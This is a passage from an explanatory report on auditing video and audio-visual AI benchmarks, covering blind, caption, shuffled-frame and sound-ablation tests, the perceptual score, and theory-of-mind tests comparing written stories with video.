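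The number of survivors also depends heavily on the five-point tolerance, rising to 45 with three points and falling to 19 with eight. The count of 35 breaks without any visual input changes least of all the counts when the rule is stricter or the reference is stronger. It stays between 29 and 35 in these recounts, but rises to 49 with the eight-point tolerance. As with text-only probes, surviving the audit only means resisting these particular attackers.

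### Older and newer benchmarks

Five of the 26 benchmarks released through 2024 (19%) break before any visual input, compared with 30 of the 89 released in 2025 and 2026 (34%). The share that breaks on the options is about 15% in both periods. The increase comes from the text and pool levels, where newer benchmarks account for 17 of the 18 breaks. The reference model scores far above chance on most of the newer benchmarks that break on text, so excessive difficulty doesn't explain why they break.

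Song and colleagues suggest that this happens because people use language models to write or refine questions, which can make it possible to work out the answer from the text. That fits what happened on ALLVB, but a comparison by release year can't separate this cause from other changes in how people build benchmarks. Leakage is a less likely explanation, because older benchmarks have had more time to get into training data, yet they are harder to answer blind.

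The difference is in the same direction in every recount, including the one limited to relevant attacks, where the shares are 15% and 28%. But all the recounts use the same 26 older benchmarks. If two more of these had been broken, their share would have risen from 19% to 27%, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

### What a caption test shows

In the audit's caption test, a small captioning model, AuroraCap-7B, described each of the 32 frames in one short sentence, without access to the question, the options or the other frames. Claude Opus 5 then answered the question from the 32 sentences, given in order.

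Complete frame-level results exist for 78 benchmarks. Captions came within five points of the video score on 23 of them and exceeded it on nine. A single frame came within five points on only eight. The comparison favors captions because they cover 32 moments instead of one.

One question in NExT-QA, a benchmark of questions about short clips, is why a blade stopped moving at the end of a video. The options are that a baby stopped it, it had no battery, the man stopped it, a lady pressed a button, or a girl pulled the sockets. The captions describe a man in a garden with a small drone and never mention a baby, a lady or a girl. Claude correctly chose the man, probably by ruling out the people the captions didn't mention.

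A successful caption test shows that a general description, written without knowledge of the question, contains enough to answer it. It doesn't show that the benchmark can be solved without perception, because the captioner had already recognized the man, the drone and the garden. The result still matters for a benchmark meant to test understanding of video, because the captioner never compared two frames, followed a movement or looked for anything in particular. If its captions are enough to answer the questions, the benchmark can't distinguish a captioner paired with a good reader from a model that does all three.

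A caption score also includes whatever the reader could answer from the question alone, so it makes sense only next to the blind score. These are the audit's figures for four benchmarks, in percent:

| Benchmark | Question and options | One frame | Captions of 32 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLVB | 73 | 70 | 72 | 73 |
| NExT-QA | 59 | 75 | 78 | 83 |
| Vinoground | 50 | 54 | 76 | 86 |
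| MME-VideoOCR | 43 | 58 | 52 | 84 |

(Different models produced some of these figures, so small differences mean little.)

On ALLVB, a model scores almost as well with captions as with frames, but it does about as well with the question alone, so the captions add nothing. On NExT-QA, captions add 19 points over the question alone, and this gain comes from the visual information the captioner extracted from the video.

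Vinoground tests the order of events and has two options per question, so chance is 50%. A single frame barely helps, but captions provide most of the gain over chance that the video does. Text can evidently convey the order of events if its sentences are in the right sequence.

MME-VideoOCR tests whether models can read text that appears in videos. One-sentence captions give lower scores on it than a single frame does, presumably because a short description rarely includes the words on a sign or label. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a detailed description of the whole video, the score rose to 68%. A low score on a caption test may therefore mean that the questions need the pictures, or only that the captions were poor. Before claiming that the pictures are needed, a designer should try the best captioner available.

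### Single frames and shuffled frames

Replacing a video with a single frame removes everything that happens over time but keeps one complete picture. In the audit, models given a single frame scored a median of only 3.3 points higher than the better blind reader. A single frame helps most with questions about what is in the scene. Five of the seven benchmarks that mainly ask about object identity can be solved from one frame.

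Shuffling a video's frames removes only their order. Among the benchmarks with full results, 51 could not be solved from text, captions or a single frame. On these, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy with shuffled frames, and 78% with frames from only a tenth of the video. Because of how these benchmarks were selected, the 96% isn't just the result of easy questions.

These percentages include correct guesses, as the mirage score does, so they can make a large drop in accuracy look moderate. On Vinoground, shuffling the frames left 66% of the original accuracy. That is an accuracy of roughly 55%, where guessing gives 50%, so less than a fifth of the margin over chance remained.

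Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, had earlier found that shuffling the frames made little difference to the scores of a range of models, from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to small open ones. Some scores rose, including Gemini 1.5 Pro's on EgoSchema and GPT-4o's on NExT-QA. They take this as a sign that the benchmarks may not test whether a model follows events over time.

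Another explanation is that the models ignore order even when a question depends on it. Such a model would score the same with shuffled frames on any benchmark, however well designed. But on TVBench, which was built to test order, shuffling cut accuracy to 48% of its original level, or about what guessing would give. This suggests that ignoring order isn't the full explanation for current models.

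Accuracy alone can't show which explanation applies to a particular question. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* makes a similar point about wrong answers, which can occur because a model never detected something in the video or because its expectations overrode what it had detected. The paper uses five tests to distinguish these failures, including one for combining information across frames and one for expectations about what usually happens next.

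A model might also work out the original order of shuffled frames. In a video of someone baking, some frames show batter and others show a finished cake, so a model that knows how baking works can put them in sequence. It could then still answer a question about what happened first, even though the answer depends on order.

### Labeling each question by the least input it needs

Auditing a benchmark as a whole can hide a lot of variation between questions. Some researchers therefore test models on each question with partial inputs and label the question by the least input a model needs to answer it.

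Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort the questions. If both models answer correctly without the video, the question counts as answerable from text. If both need the video but are still correct after two random shuffles of the frames, it counts as semantic, meaning it depends on what the frames show but not on their order. If at least one model is correct with the frames in order and wrong after shuffling, it counts as temporal. All remaining questions are labelled "others", including those that are too hard, badly written or dependent on sound.

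| Benchmark | Text | Semantic | Temporal | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 34.8% | 37.6% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| Video-MME | 31.1% | 30.0% | 13.7% | 25.1% |
| EgoSchema | 26.6% | 36.4% | 9.0% | 28.0% |
| LVBench | 9.0% | 20.7% | 22.9% | 47.3% |

Across the seven benchmarks that they labeled, between 9% and 23% of the questions counted as temporal.

Even those figures may be too high, because the rule for temporal questions is easy to satisfy by luck. Suppose that both models guess at random on a four-option question. Each has a 1/4 chance of being right with the frames in order and a 3/4 chance of being wrong after a shuffle, so

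chance that one model fits the pattern = 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16

chance that at least one of two models does = 1 − (13/16)² = 34%

A second shuffle raises the chance further. So some of the questions labeled temporal are probably just too hard for both models. This may be one reason LVBench, which has by far the most questions in the "others" category, also has the largest share of temporal questions.

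The labels can still show where a difference between two models comes from. On EgoSchema's 500 questions, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 65.8% and LLaVA-Video-7B scored 61.8%, a lead of 20 questions. Questions labelled as answerable from text account for 17 of those 20. LLaVA-Video-7B led on the temporal questions, 46.7% to 37.8%, but there are only 45 of them, so the difference is four questions. It is safe to conclude that Qwen2-VL-7B's overall lead has little to do with video, but not that LLaVA-Video-7B understands time better.

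### Intended and measured labels

Designers usually label questions by what they intend each one to test. *DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with measurements on its own 2,023 questions about training videos in which actors show how to care for people with dementia. One reason to expect order to matter is that the meaning of an action can depend on what happened just before it. For example, a person who pushes a caregiver's hand away may have been startled by a sudden touch, or may be in pain.

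Sheikholeslami and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B to write questions, 77.7% of which were meant to require frames in order. They then ran GPT-4o on every question with no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames. Only 34.8% of the questions needed the frames in order, and about half could be answered with no frames, compared with the intended 12.4%. They attribute the gap to the question writer receiving only a machine-written record of the video, which combined the transcript with a description of selected frames. Questions about a written sequence tend to be answerable from text, and questions written from plot synopses have the same weakness.

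They guarded against lucky guesses more carefully than Feng and colleagues did. They asked GPT-4o each question five times under each condition, with the options in a different order each time, and counted the question as passed only if all five answers were correct. Random guessing would pass a four-option question about one time in a thousand.

But this strictness also overcounts the questions that need the video. If GPT-4o answers a question correctly four times out of five without frames, the question still counts as needing the video. This seems to have happened often, since GPT-4o scored 80.1% on all the questions with no frames. Even if it got every question in the text-answerable half right, it must also have got about 60% of the others right, which supposedly need the video. The true share of questions that require ordered frames could therefore be well below 34.8%.

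The labels also carry over unevenly to other models. On 297 questions, Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered 55.3% of the temporal questions with no frames and 72.7% with 32 frames, a fairly small gain for questions that are meant to be impossible without the video. The labels worked much better for questions that need some visual evidence but not its order, where the model got 20.9% right with no frames and 74.1% with eight.

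Using one model to filter questions also limits what the benchmark can contain. The pipeline discarded any question that GPT-4o couldn't answer even with the frames in order, so GPT-4o could answer every remaining question when the designers tested it. Sheikholeslami and colleagues recommend using several models that aren't among those being compared.

### Agreement between three models

*Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 video benchmarks with six tests, each using three models. Three of the tests replace the visual input with nothing, a transcript of the soundtrack, or captions. The other three keep some of the pictures but remove their order. They supply only the middle frame, shuffle the frames, or use a program that matches individual frames to the words of the question. A question counts as having a shortcut if all three models answer it correctly in any one test.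 By this rule, 54% of the questions could be answered without visual input or without information about time.

A question counts as having a shortcut only if all three models answer it correctly in the same test. If one correct model were enough, the share of questions with a shortcut would rise from 54% to 92.7%, but that figure would be almost meaningless. Six tests with three models each give 18 attempts at every question, and 18 random guesses at a four-option question would include at least one correct answer 99% of the time. When all three models must be correct in the same test, random guessing would flag only about 9% of the questions, assuming that the models guess independently, so it can't explain most of the 54%.

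The 54% also includes very different kinds of questions. The blind test flagged 2,751 questions, the caption test flagged 6,703 and the shuffling test flagged 8,280, with many flagged by more than one test. A question that only the shuffling test flags may still require a model to process the frames closely. Lim and colleagues describe all of these questions as solvable without understanding video, which is fair only if understanding video means following events in time.

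Lim and colleagues also had people check the shuffling test, which gives the best available evidence of how often it goes wrong. The reviewers looked at the 1,758 questions that only this test had flagged and restored 804 of them (46%) because answering them does depend on the order of events. One restored question asks what a baseball umpire did after the second ball, and the answer is that he got down on one knee. A viewer has to find the second ball to be sure of this. But if the umpire kneels only once in the clip and the other options describe things he never does, a model can pick the right answer from a single frame of him kneeling, wherever that frame appears in the sequence.

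## Removing or swapping sound and picture one at a time

Most videos have two channels, sound and picture, and a question about a video may depend on one of them, both or neither. Researchers test this by running a model with both channels, with only the sound and with only the picture. Ideally, they also add a blind run with neither channel, because a model with only the sound can still use the wording of the question and the options.

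### Deleting, blanking and swapping

An evaluator can take away a soundtrack in three ways: delete it and send only the frames, blank it with a silent track of the same length, or swap it for the soundtrack of a different item. Suppose the question is what Tomas does when the kettle whistles. With the sound deleted, the model has no information about the whistle. With a silent track, it might conclude that the kettle never whistled. With a swapped track, it might receive football crowd noise alongside frames of a kitchen.

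These methods can give different scores, as Ye and colleagues found with gray and missing images. A swap can also mislead a model, as the wrong film titles did in the experiment by Ghermi and colleagues.

Removing a channel doesn't always remove its content. If a video has subtitles printed on the frames, a model can read the speech with the sound off. *EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,027 questions meant to require both sound and picture, leaves out such videos for this reason.

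### The Perceptual Score

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) turned swapping into a standard measure in *Perceptual Score*. They argue that removing a channel from a trained model is hard because the model mixes the channels internally. Swapping also doesn't require choosing settings, such as how gray a blank image should be.

One test replaces an item's sound or picture with that of a randomly chosen item and leaves everything else unchanged. It repeats the swap five times for each item and averages the accuracy.

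perceptual score = (accuracy with the correct channel − accuracy with the channel shuffled) ÷ Z

Z is a normalizing factor, and there are two versions of it:

task normalization: Z = 1 − accuracy of always giving the most common answer

model normalization: Z = accuracy with the correct channel

The first version makes it easier to compare benchmarks, and the second is for comparing models on the same benchmark. A score of zero means that shuffling the channel did not change accuracy. A negative score means that the model did better with the wrong channel than with the correct one.

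In this made-up example, always giving the most common answer scores 25%, and both models fall to that level when the sound is shuffled:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the correct sound | 70% | 40% |
| Accuracy with shuffled sound | 25% | 25% |
| Score with task normalization | 45 ÷ 75 = 0.60 | 15 ÷ 75 = 0.20 |
| Score with model normalization | 45 ÷ 70 = 0.64 | 15 ÷ 40 = 0.38 |

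Gat and colleagues introduced model normalization so that a model wouldn't score higher just for being more accurate, but it only partly works here. Both models lost their entire advantage over the constant answer, yet Model A still scores higher. Dividing each model's drop in accuracy by that advantage instead (45 points for Model A and 15 for Model B) would give both a score of 1.

Gat and colleagues found that, on several benchmarks of questions and dialogue about images, newer and more accurate models tended to rely less on the image than older ones. Judged by accuracy alone, the models would have seemed to be getting steadily better at understanding images.

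### Drops caused by unfamiliar input

A model can do worse after an ablation because it lost evidence or because the input became unfamiliar. A model trained on videos with matching sound has probably never received a cooking lesson with the noise of a football match, and it might make mistakes even on a question about the color of the pan. One way to separate these causes is to include questions that don't need the channel being removed or replaced. If scores on those questions also fall, lost evidence isn't the whole explanation.

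*RVG-Bench* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,890 queries that ask a model to find a moment in a video, such as the action that caused a burglar to fall. The score for each query is the time shared by the model's interval and the correct one, divided by the total time the two cover. The table gives the average score, multiplied by 100, with the sound and then without it, grouped by what each query is supposed to need.

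| Model | Picture only | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.1 → 24.9 | 42.5 → 33.7 |
| ChronusOmni | 25.6 → 23.8 | 23.7 → 18.2 | 21.1 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 8.8 → 10.9 | 15.9 → 10.0 | 11.2 → 10.2 |

Without sound, Gemini 3 Pro dropped 28 points on the queries that need sound but did slightly better on those that need only the picture, so unfamiliar input is an unlikely reason for the drop. The result for ChronusOmni is less clear because it also lost 1.8 points on the picture-only queries, about a third of the 5.5 points it lost on the queries that need sound.

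Gemini 3 Pro also kept most of its score on the queries labeled as needing both sound and picture, which suggests that the picture alone is enough for many of them. The labels aren't fully reliable, because Gemini 3 Pro itself assigned them.

### The same questions with different models

*MMOU* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 20,000 questions on 11,877 web videos. Annotators watched each video and wrote questions meant to require both sound and picture. Each question has ten options, so chance accuracy is 10%.

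| Input | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 35.1% | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| Picture only | 39.9% | 36.1% | 36.3% |
| Both | 57.5% | 55.2% | 36.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.6 points higher with both sound and picture than with the picture alone, but Qwen3-Omni gained nothing from the sound. An evaluator who tested only Qwen3-Omni might have concluded that the questions don't need the sound. The result of an ablation therefore depends on the model as well as the benchmark. A large gain from adding the sound is good evidence that it helps with the questions. When there is no gain, either the questions don't need the sound or the model can't use it.

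The result also depends on how the evaluator runs the model. In Goel and colleagues' main results, Qwen3-Omni scored 46.0% with both sound and picture, almost ten points more than in the ablation. When it had to answer in its own words, another model rated its answers 1.28 out of 5 with sound alone, 1.62 with the picture alone and 2.81 with both. Qwen3-Omni can evidently benefit from both channels, so its zero gain in the table shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

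The scores of 35% to 40% with sound or picture alone seem high for questions that need both, but much of that performance may come from the text. Qwen3-235B, a language model given only the questions and options, scored 37.5%. Goel and colleagues conclude that the text provides few clues to the answers, although 37.5% is nearly four times the score expected from guessing.

One clue is the option "None of the above". In the main test of 15,000 questions, it replaces the correct answer in 2,000 questions and a wrong one in another 2,000. A program could choose it whenever it appears and guess otherwise:

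(2,000 + 10% of 11,000) ÷ 15,000 = 3,100 ÷ 15,000 = 21%

That is twice the chance score, without any understanding of the question.

### Adding up two channels or combining them

A model can benefit from both sound and picture without relating one to the other. If a clip has laughter in the soundtrack and balloons in the picture, each makes "birthday party" a more likely answer. The model could score the sound and the picture separately and add the scores.

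Other questions can't be answered this way. Suppose a clip has a man's or a woman's voice and shows a man or a woman speaking, and the question is whether the voice fits the person. Let s be the score from the sound and p the score from the picture, with a positive total meaning "yes". To get all four cases right, a model that only adds would need:

s(man) + p(man) > 0 and s(woman) + p(woman) > 0

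s(man) + p(woman) < 0 and s(woman) + p(man) < 0

The two sums in the first line add up to the same total as the two in the second. That total would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A model that answers all four cases correctly must therefore relate the voice to the face.

Hessel and Lee (2020) developed a method for telling these two kinds of model apart. As Gat and colleagues describe it, the method uses models that each depend on only one channel to approximate a model that uses several. If the approximation is as accurate as the original, adding up separate clues can explain the original's accuracy. If the approximation is less accurate, the difference is evidence that combining the channels helped.

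Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model combined sound and picture. On EvaOmni, the model MiMo-V2.5 scored 30.0% with sound alone, 26.8% with the picture alone and 56.8% with both, which is exactly the sum of the first two. The model might have answered some questions from the sound and others from the picture, without relating the two. It might also have answered many questions that it failed with either channel alone. Researchers have to compare the answers question by question to find out.

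Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniReasoning*, made this comparison on 750 questions about videos. They counted how many questions a model got right with at least one channel on its own, then compared that total with its score when it had both. Across three models and two question formats, having both channels was better by 9.9 to 26.7 points. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus answered 212 questions only when it had both, and missed 77 that it had answered from one channel:

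(212 − 77) ÷ 750 = 18 percentage points

The gain therefore doesn't come only from questions that either channel could answer alone. But it doesn't prove that the models combined the channels, because partial clues can also add up. Suppose the sound rules out options A and B, and the picture rules out A and C. A model with one channel guesses between two options and is right half the time. If the guesses are independent, at least one of the two single-channel runs is right 75% of the time. A model with both channels can eliminate everything but D and is always right, so it gains 25 points over that 75% just by adding up what each channel excludes.

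The way Lin and colleagues selected their questions also favors this result. They kept a question only if a model answered it correctly with both channels and failed when given only the text, the sound or the picture. The gains might be smaller on unfiltered questions.

### WorldSense from text, sound or picture alone

Hu and colleagues checked WorldSense, a multiple-choice benchmark on real-world videos that is meant to test sound and picture together, by giving models one channel at a time. For each kind of input, they ran two models twice and counted a question as answerable only if all four answers were correct.

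| Input besides the question and options | All four runs right | First model right twice | Second model right twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| Sound | 14.2% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| Picture | 15.7% | 25.5% | 39.8% |

Four independent guesses at a four-option question would all be right only 0.4% of the time, so luck explains very little of the first column. But the rule can miss questions that only one of the two models can answer. With sound, for example, Qwen3-Omni was right twice on 46.0% of the questions and Audio Flamingo 3 on 20.7%.

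Lin and colleagues tested a stronger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, on WorldSense without sound, and it scored 57.9%, compared with 15.7% in the check by Hu and colleagues. The 57.9% is one model's accuracy, including lucky guesses, while the 15.7% requires two models to agree. Hu and colleagues warn that their percentages are not the share of flawed questions.

The three percentages also cannot be added together, because a model that can answer a question from the text may also answer it correctly when it has the sound or the picture. For example, one question is about the order of steps in testing a fuel pump, and only one option puts them in a sensible order, so a model can pick that option with or without the video.

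Another question asks which instrument is on the right of the screen. The options are guitar, cello, banjo and guzheng (a Chinese zither), and a model can identify the guzheng by its sound without seeing the picture. The question still requires perception, so it would be acceptable in a general test of video understanding, but it can't show that a model uses sound and picture together.

In the same check, only 1.8% of EvaOmni questions were answerable from text and 1.0% from sound. These figures are low partly because Hu and colleagues had used two of the same models to screen the questions.

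### A drop of three questions

*SAVU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can locate things by combining sound and picture. In one example, the picture shows a red box and a guitarist, while a man speaks out of view. To work out where the man is relative to the box, a model has to locate the box relative to the guitarist by sight and the voice relative to the guitar by sound.

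All 12 models scored higher with both sound and picture than with only one. Scores fell by an average of 4.3 points without the picture and 3.5 points without the sound. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that both contribute.

However, the spatial-reasoning part has only 81 questions, so each is worth 1.23 points. The average drops amount to about 3.5 questions without the picture and 2.8 without the sound. Five of the 12 models answered only one fewer question correctly without the picture.

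Such small drops can easily be due to chance. When a drop is small, its standard error is roughly:

√(number of answers that switch between right and wrong) ÷ number of questions

If a third of the answers switch, the standard error is √27 ÷ 81, or 6.4 percentage points. On a test with 15,000 questions, like the main part of MMOU, it would be √5,000 ÷ 15,000, or 0.5 points. A 3.5-point drop would be convincing on the larger test but would mean little for one model on the smaller one. All 12 models did worse, which is stronger evidence, but they answered the same 81 questions, so their results aren't independent.

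A bigger problem is that the models were barely better than guessing even with both channels. Of the 81 questions, 66 have two options and 15 have four, so random guessing would score 45.4% on average. The models scored between 42.0% and 51.9%, all within about one standard error of that. If a model is only guessing, removing a channel can't take away evidence it was using. Without the picture, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite fell to 34.6%, well below chance. Losing evidence can lower a model's score to chance but not below it, so at least part of this drop must have another cause, such as luck, a change in how the model guesses or a failure to give a usable answer.

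Most models also received sound that lacked the necessary evidence. Eleven of the 12 got a mono mix, which removes the differences between audio channels that indicate where a sound comes from. Spatial-Omni, the only model given the full four-channel recording, was one of the two best but scored only 51.9%. People who listened to a version with directional cues got 85% right on a sample of 30 questions. The small drops therefore reflect how little the models could use the sound, and don't show that the questions can be answered without it.

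Chen and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the correct intermediate facts for each question, such as where the relevant sounds came from. Its score rose from 49.4% to 77.8%, a gain of 23 out of 81 questions. The gain is large enough to be convincing even on such a small test, and it suggests that the model's main difficulty was extracting these facts from the recordings.

### Transcripts in place of recordings

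Deleting the sound removes words, tone, music and background noise at once. Evaluators can replace the recording with a transcript to find out how much the words alone contribute. Hu and colleagues did this on EvaOmni, using a timestamped transcript from speech-recognition software.

| Input to MiMo-V2.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 23.8% |
| Recording | 30.0% |
| Picture | 26.8% |
| Picture and transcript | 48.7% |
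| Picture and recording | 56.8% |

Adding the transcript to the picture raised accuracy by 21.9 points, while adding the sound recording instead raised it by 30.0. The transcript provided about 73% of the benefit of the sound, even though the benchmark was designed to require both sound and picture. The same model processed both versions, so the difference isn't due to a stronger model.

Tone and music may not account for all of the remaining 8.1 points, or about 83 questions. Hu and colleagues note that errors in the transcript or its timestamps may also have contributed. Repeating the test with a corrected transcript would help separate these causes. If the score rose to match the one achieved with the recording, the missing information would have been in the words and their timing.

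The questions in MMOU illustrate what a transcript can and can't replace. All of them also involve the picture, but they need different things from the sound:

| What the question asks | What it needs from the sound | Is it in a plain transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| What a man does right after somebody on the radio says "so, my wife and I" | Words and their timing | Yes, with timestamps |
| How a character sounds when reading jokes from a phone | A confused tone of voice | No |
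| How the noise of a saw changes as it cuts wood | A rise in pitch | No |
| What happens as the song "Jump Around" begins | The start of the music | Only if it includes the lyrics |
| What can be heard as a woman smiles before the credits | Applause | No |

A more detailed text could include some of what a plain transcript leaves out, such as the audience applauding. Goel and colleagues tried this by having models describe the sound and picture of each MMOU video, then giving the merged descriptions to a language model. Qwen3-235B scored 33.1% with the merged description and 37.5% with only the question and options. They conclude that descriptions are not enough for these questions. But because the model did worse with the descriptions than with no information about the video, the descriptions may have been too misleading or distracting to be a fair test of what text can convey.

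Questions about music seem to be especially hard for current models, even when they have the recording. Lin and colleagues report scores by type of sound on OmniVideoBench, another audio-visual benchmark. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus got 42.3% on music, 53.3% on speech and 64.9% on other sounds, and most of the other models also did worst on music. If a model scores about the same on such questions with the transcript as with the recording, it could therefore be because the model can't use the music, even if the answer depends on it.

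## Written stories and videos as tests of understanding people

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel, and to use this to predict what they will do. Most tests of theory of mind in language models use written stories. In everyday life, people also rely on what they see and hear, such as a glance, a pause or a tone of voice, which a story puts into words.

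### The same scene watched and read

In this invented scene, Nadia drops her car keys into a bowl by the front door and goes upstairs. Her father takes them out and shuts them in a drawer. Her brother Sam, reading at the table, looks up as the drawer closes, then returns to his book. When Nadia comes down, she asks Sam whether he has seen her keys. He glances at their father and, after a moment, says no.

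A written test might describe a scene like this: "While Nadia was upstairs, her father hid her keys in a drawer. Sam saw him do it. When Nadia asked Sam if he knew where the keys were, he hesitated and said no."

| Stated in the story | What a viewer has to do |
|---|---|
| Nadia was upstairs | Notice that she is out of the room when the keys move, and remember it |
| Her father hid her keys | Recognise the small object in his hand as the keys from the bowl |
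| Sam saw him do it | Follow a brief look and judge whether the drawer was in view |
| Sam hesitated | Tell a meaningful pause from an ordinary one |

The reader still has to infer that Nadia expects to find the keys in the bowl, and that Sam is probably covering for his father. Psychologists call the question about Nadia a false-belief test, because the reader has to set aside where the keys really are to answer it. But the relevant details are easy to pick out, since a three-sentence story contains little else. A film of the scene might also show a cat, a ringing phone and the title of Sam's book.

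### Current models on written stories

*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes 591 illustrated stories based on a booklet that psychologists use to test theory of mind. In one story, a boy called Leo tells his mother that he wants a toy race car, then changes his mind and shouts to her that he would rather have a robot. The text states that the shop was noisy and she didn't hear him.

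In 399 of the stories, the text contains everything needed to answer the questions. A model passes a story only if it answers all of that story's questions correctly.

| | Text only | Text and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.7% | 86.5% |
| People | 76.1% | 81.0% |

These models did better than people at inferring mental states from stated facts, at least by this test's scoring. People passed only 25% of the stories that combine a belief with a desire, which suggests that the answer key or the automated judge was strict.

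The pictures made little difference to the models, as expected when the text contains all the necessary facts. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could have noticed those facts from the pictures. In a pilot with the original booklet, Gemini 3 Pro passed 29 of 31 text-based stories but only 5 of the 8 that needed pictures, though 8 stories are too few to be conclusive.

### Pleasant answers in Social-IQ

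Social-IQ, released in 2019, was an early test of social understanding that used YouTube videos. A program receives a video, a question and one possible answer, and must judge whether the answer is correct. Gat and colleagues compared programs given all three with programs given only the answer.

| Program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always gives the more common verdict | 57.14% |
| Original baseline, with all inputs | 64.84% |
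| Improved model, with all inputs | 67.38% |
| Classifier trained on answers only | 68.65% |
| Ready-made sentiment program, answers only | 66.70% |

The answer-only classifier beat the original baseline by almost four points, without the video or even the question.

The explanation was that correct answers tended to be positive in tone, such as "The boy feels excited", while incorrect ones tended to use negative words, such as "uncomfortable". The sentiment program, which rates text as positive or negative, scored 66.7% without training on Social-IQ. That is close to the trained classifier's score, so sentiment probably accounts for most of what the classifier achieved.

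The video contributed very little to the baseline's score, which fell by only about one point when Gat and colleagues shuffled the videos between items. An answer like "She wants to remain strong" has no obvious sentiment, so a program would need the video to judge it.

### MMToM-QA with text, video and both

In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested people and models with text alone, video alone and both together. The videos show a simulated person looking for something in an apartment. The text lists objects in the rooms and cupboards and describes the person's actions. Each of the 600 questions offers two statements about what the person believes or wants, so chance accuracy is 50%.

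In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on a table without taking it. She may then be heading for the microwave, which, according to the text, contains a cupcake. Someone with both the video and the text can conclude that she is more likely to want the cupcake than the wine glass.

| | Text | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.5% | 68.9% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 (text) and GPT-4V (video, both) | 48.0% | 46.0% | 44.0% |
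| BIP-ALM, the researchers' own system | 70.5% | 61.2% | 76.7% |

People did better with text than with video, but the two contain different facts, so the results don't fairly compare reading with watching. The camera can't show what is inside a closed cupboard, and the text often leaves out what the person passed on the way.

How much people needed the video depended on the question. Some questions ask whether a person who is about to open a container expects to find a certain object inside. People got about 96% of these right from the text alone, and adding the video made almost no difference. On questions about goals, they scored 74.0% from text alone and 88.5% with text and video. When the person in the video opened a container and closed it without taking anything, people inferred the goal better from video alone (76.7%) than from text alone (65.0%).

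GPT-4 scored near chance on average, but it made one mistake consistently. With text alone, it was right 97% of the time when the person's belief was true, but only 12% of the time when it was false. In one false-belief question, Jennifer is looking for a cupcake and is about to open a cabinet that doesn't contain one. She presumably thinks there is a cupcake inside, but on questions like this GPT-4 usually picked the statement that matched the real contents. Because the text gave GPT-4 the facts, the error was in inference rather than perception.

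BIP-ALM converts the text and the video into a single list of facts about objects and actions. It then estimates how likely the person's actions would be if each statement were true. In simplified form, if statements A and B are equally likely to begin with:

odds of A against B = probability of the actions if A is true ÷ probability of the actions if B is true

Suppose a person who wanted the wine glass would walk past it 5% of the time, and a person who wanted the cupcake would walk past the glass 80% of the time (both figures are made up). Emily walked past the glass, so she is 16 times as likely to want the cupcake as the wine glass. The calculation is the same whether the system learned that she walked past it from the video or from the text.

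The GPT-4 scores are long out of date. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 98% of CoMMET's belief stories from text alone, so current models seem to have little trouble with beliefs in short stories. But GPT-4o, a much older model, passed 92% of them, so the stories may be much easier than MMToM-QA's questions. A high score on CoMMET's stories doesn't show that a model would do well on MMToM-QA.

*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on MMToM-QA with video alone. It scored 38.2% on 600 questions, too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be bad luck. Like GPT-4, it probably made the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

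### Written narration and video frames

Liu and colleagues state that models do significantly worse on theory-of-mind tests when they have only video, citing EgoToM as an example. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,039 questions about the goals, beliefs or next actions of people who recorded their everyday activities with a wearable camera. Models received either video frames or a written narration, in which human narrators had described the wearer's actions line by line, so text and video can be compared on the same questions.

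| Input | Goal | Belief | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, narration of the whole clip | 85% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, frames from the whole clip | 83% | 45% | 42% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, narration of the last five seconds | 68% | 44% | 36% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, frames from the last five seconds | 85% | 51% | 47% |
| People, last five seconds of video | 89% | 71% | 77% |

(Chance is 33% for goals and 25% for the others. Liu and colleagues estimated these scores from the original charts.)

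GPT-4-Turbo scored only two points lower from frames than from narration when given the whole clip, and seven to 17 points higher when given the last five seconds. The narration leaves things out. In one clip, it doesn't mention that the wearer reaches for a pair of scissors at the end.

The gap between models and people is much larger, at least for beliefs and next actions. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, scored 51.3% on beliefs and 55.6% on next actions with frames alone. But the human scores come from only four people. The answer key is also uncertain, because nobody recorded what the wearers believed. GPT-4-Turbo inferred their beliefs from what they did next, and the researchers then checked the questions.

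Liu and colleagues also developed VisionToM, which adds corrections to a model's internal activations while it answers. They calculated one set of corrections, meant to make the model attend more to the picture, by comparing its activations on normal frames with those on frames altered to mislead it. They based another set, meant to improve reasoning, on comparisons of correct and incorrect answers.

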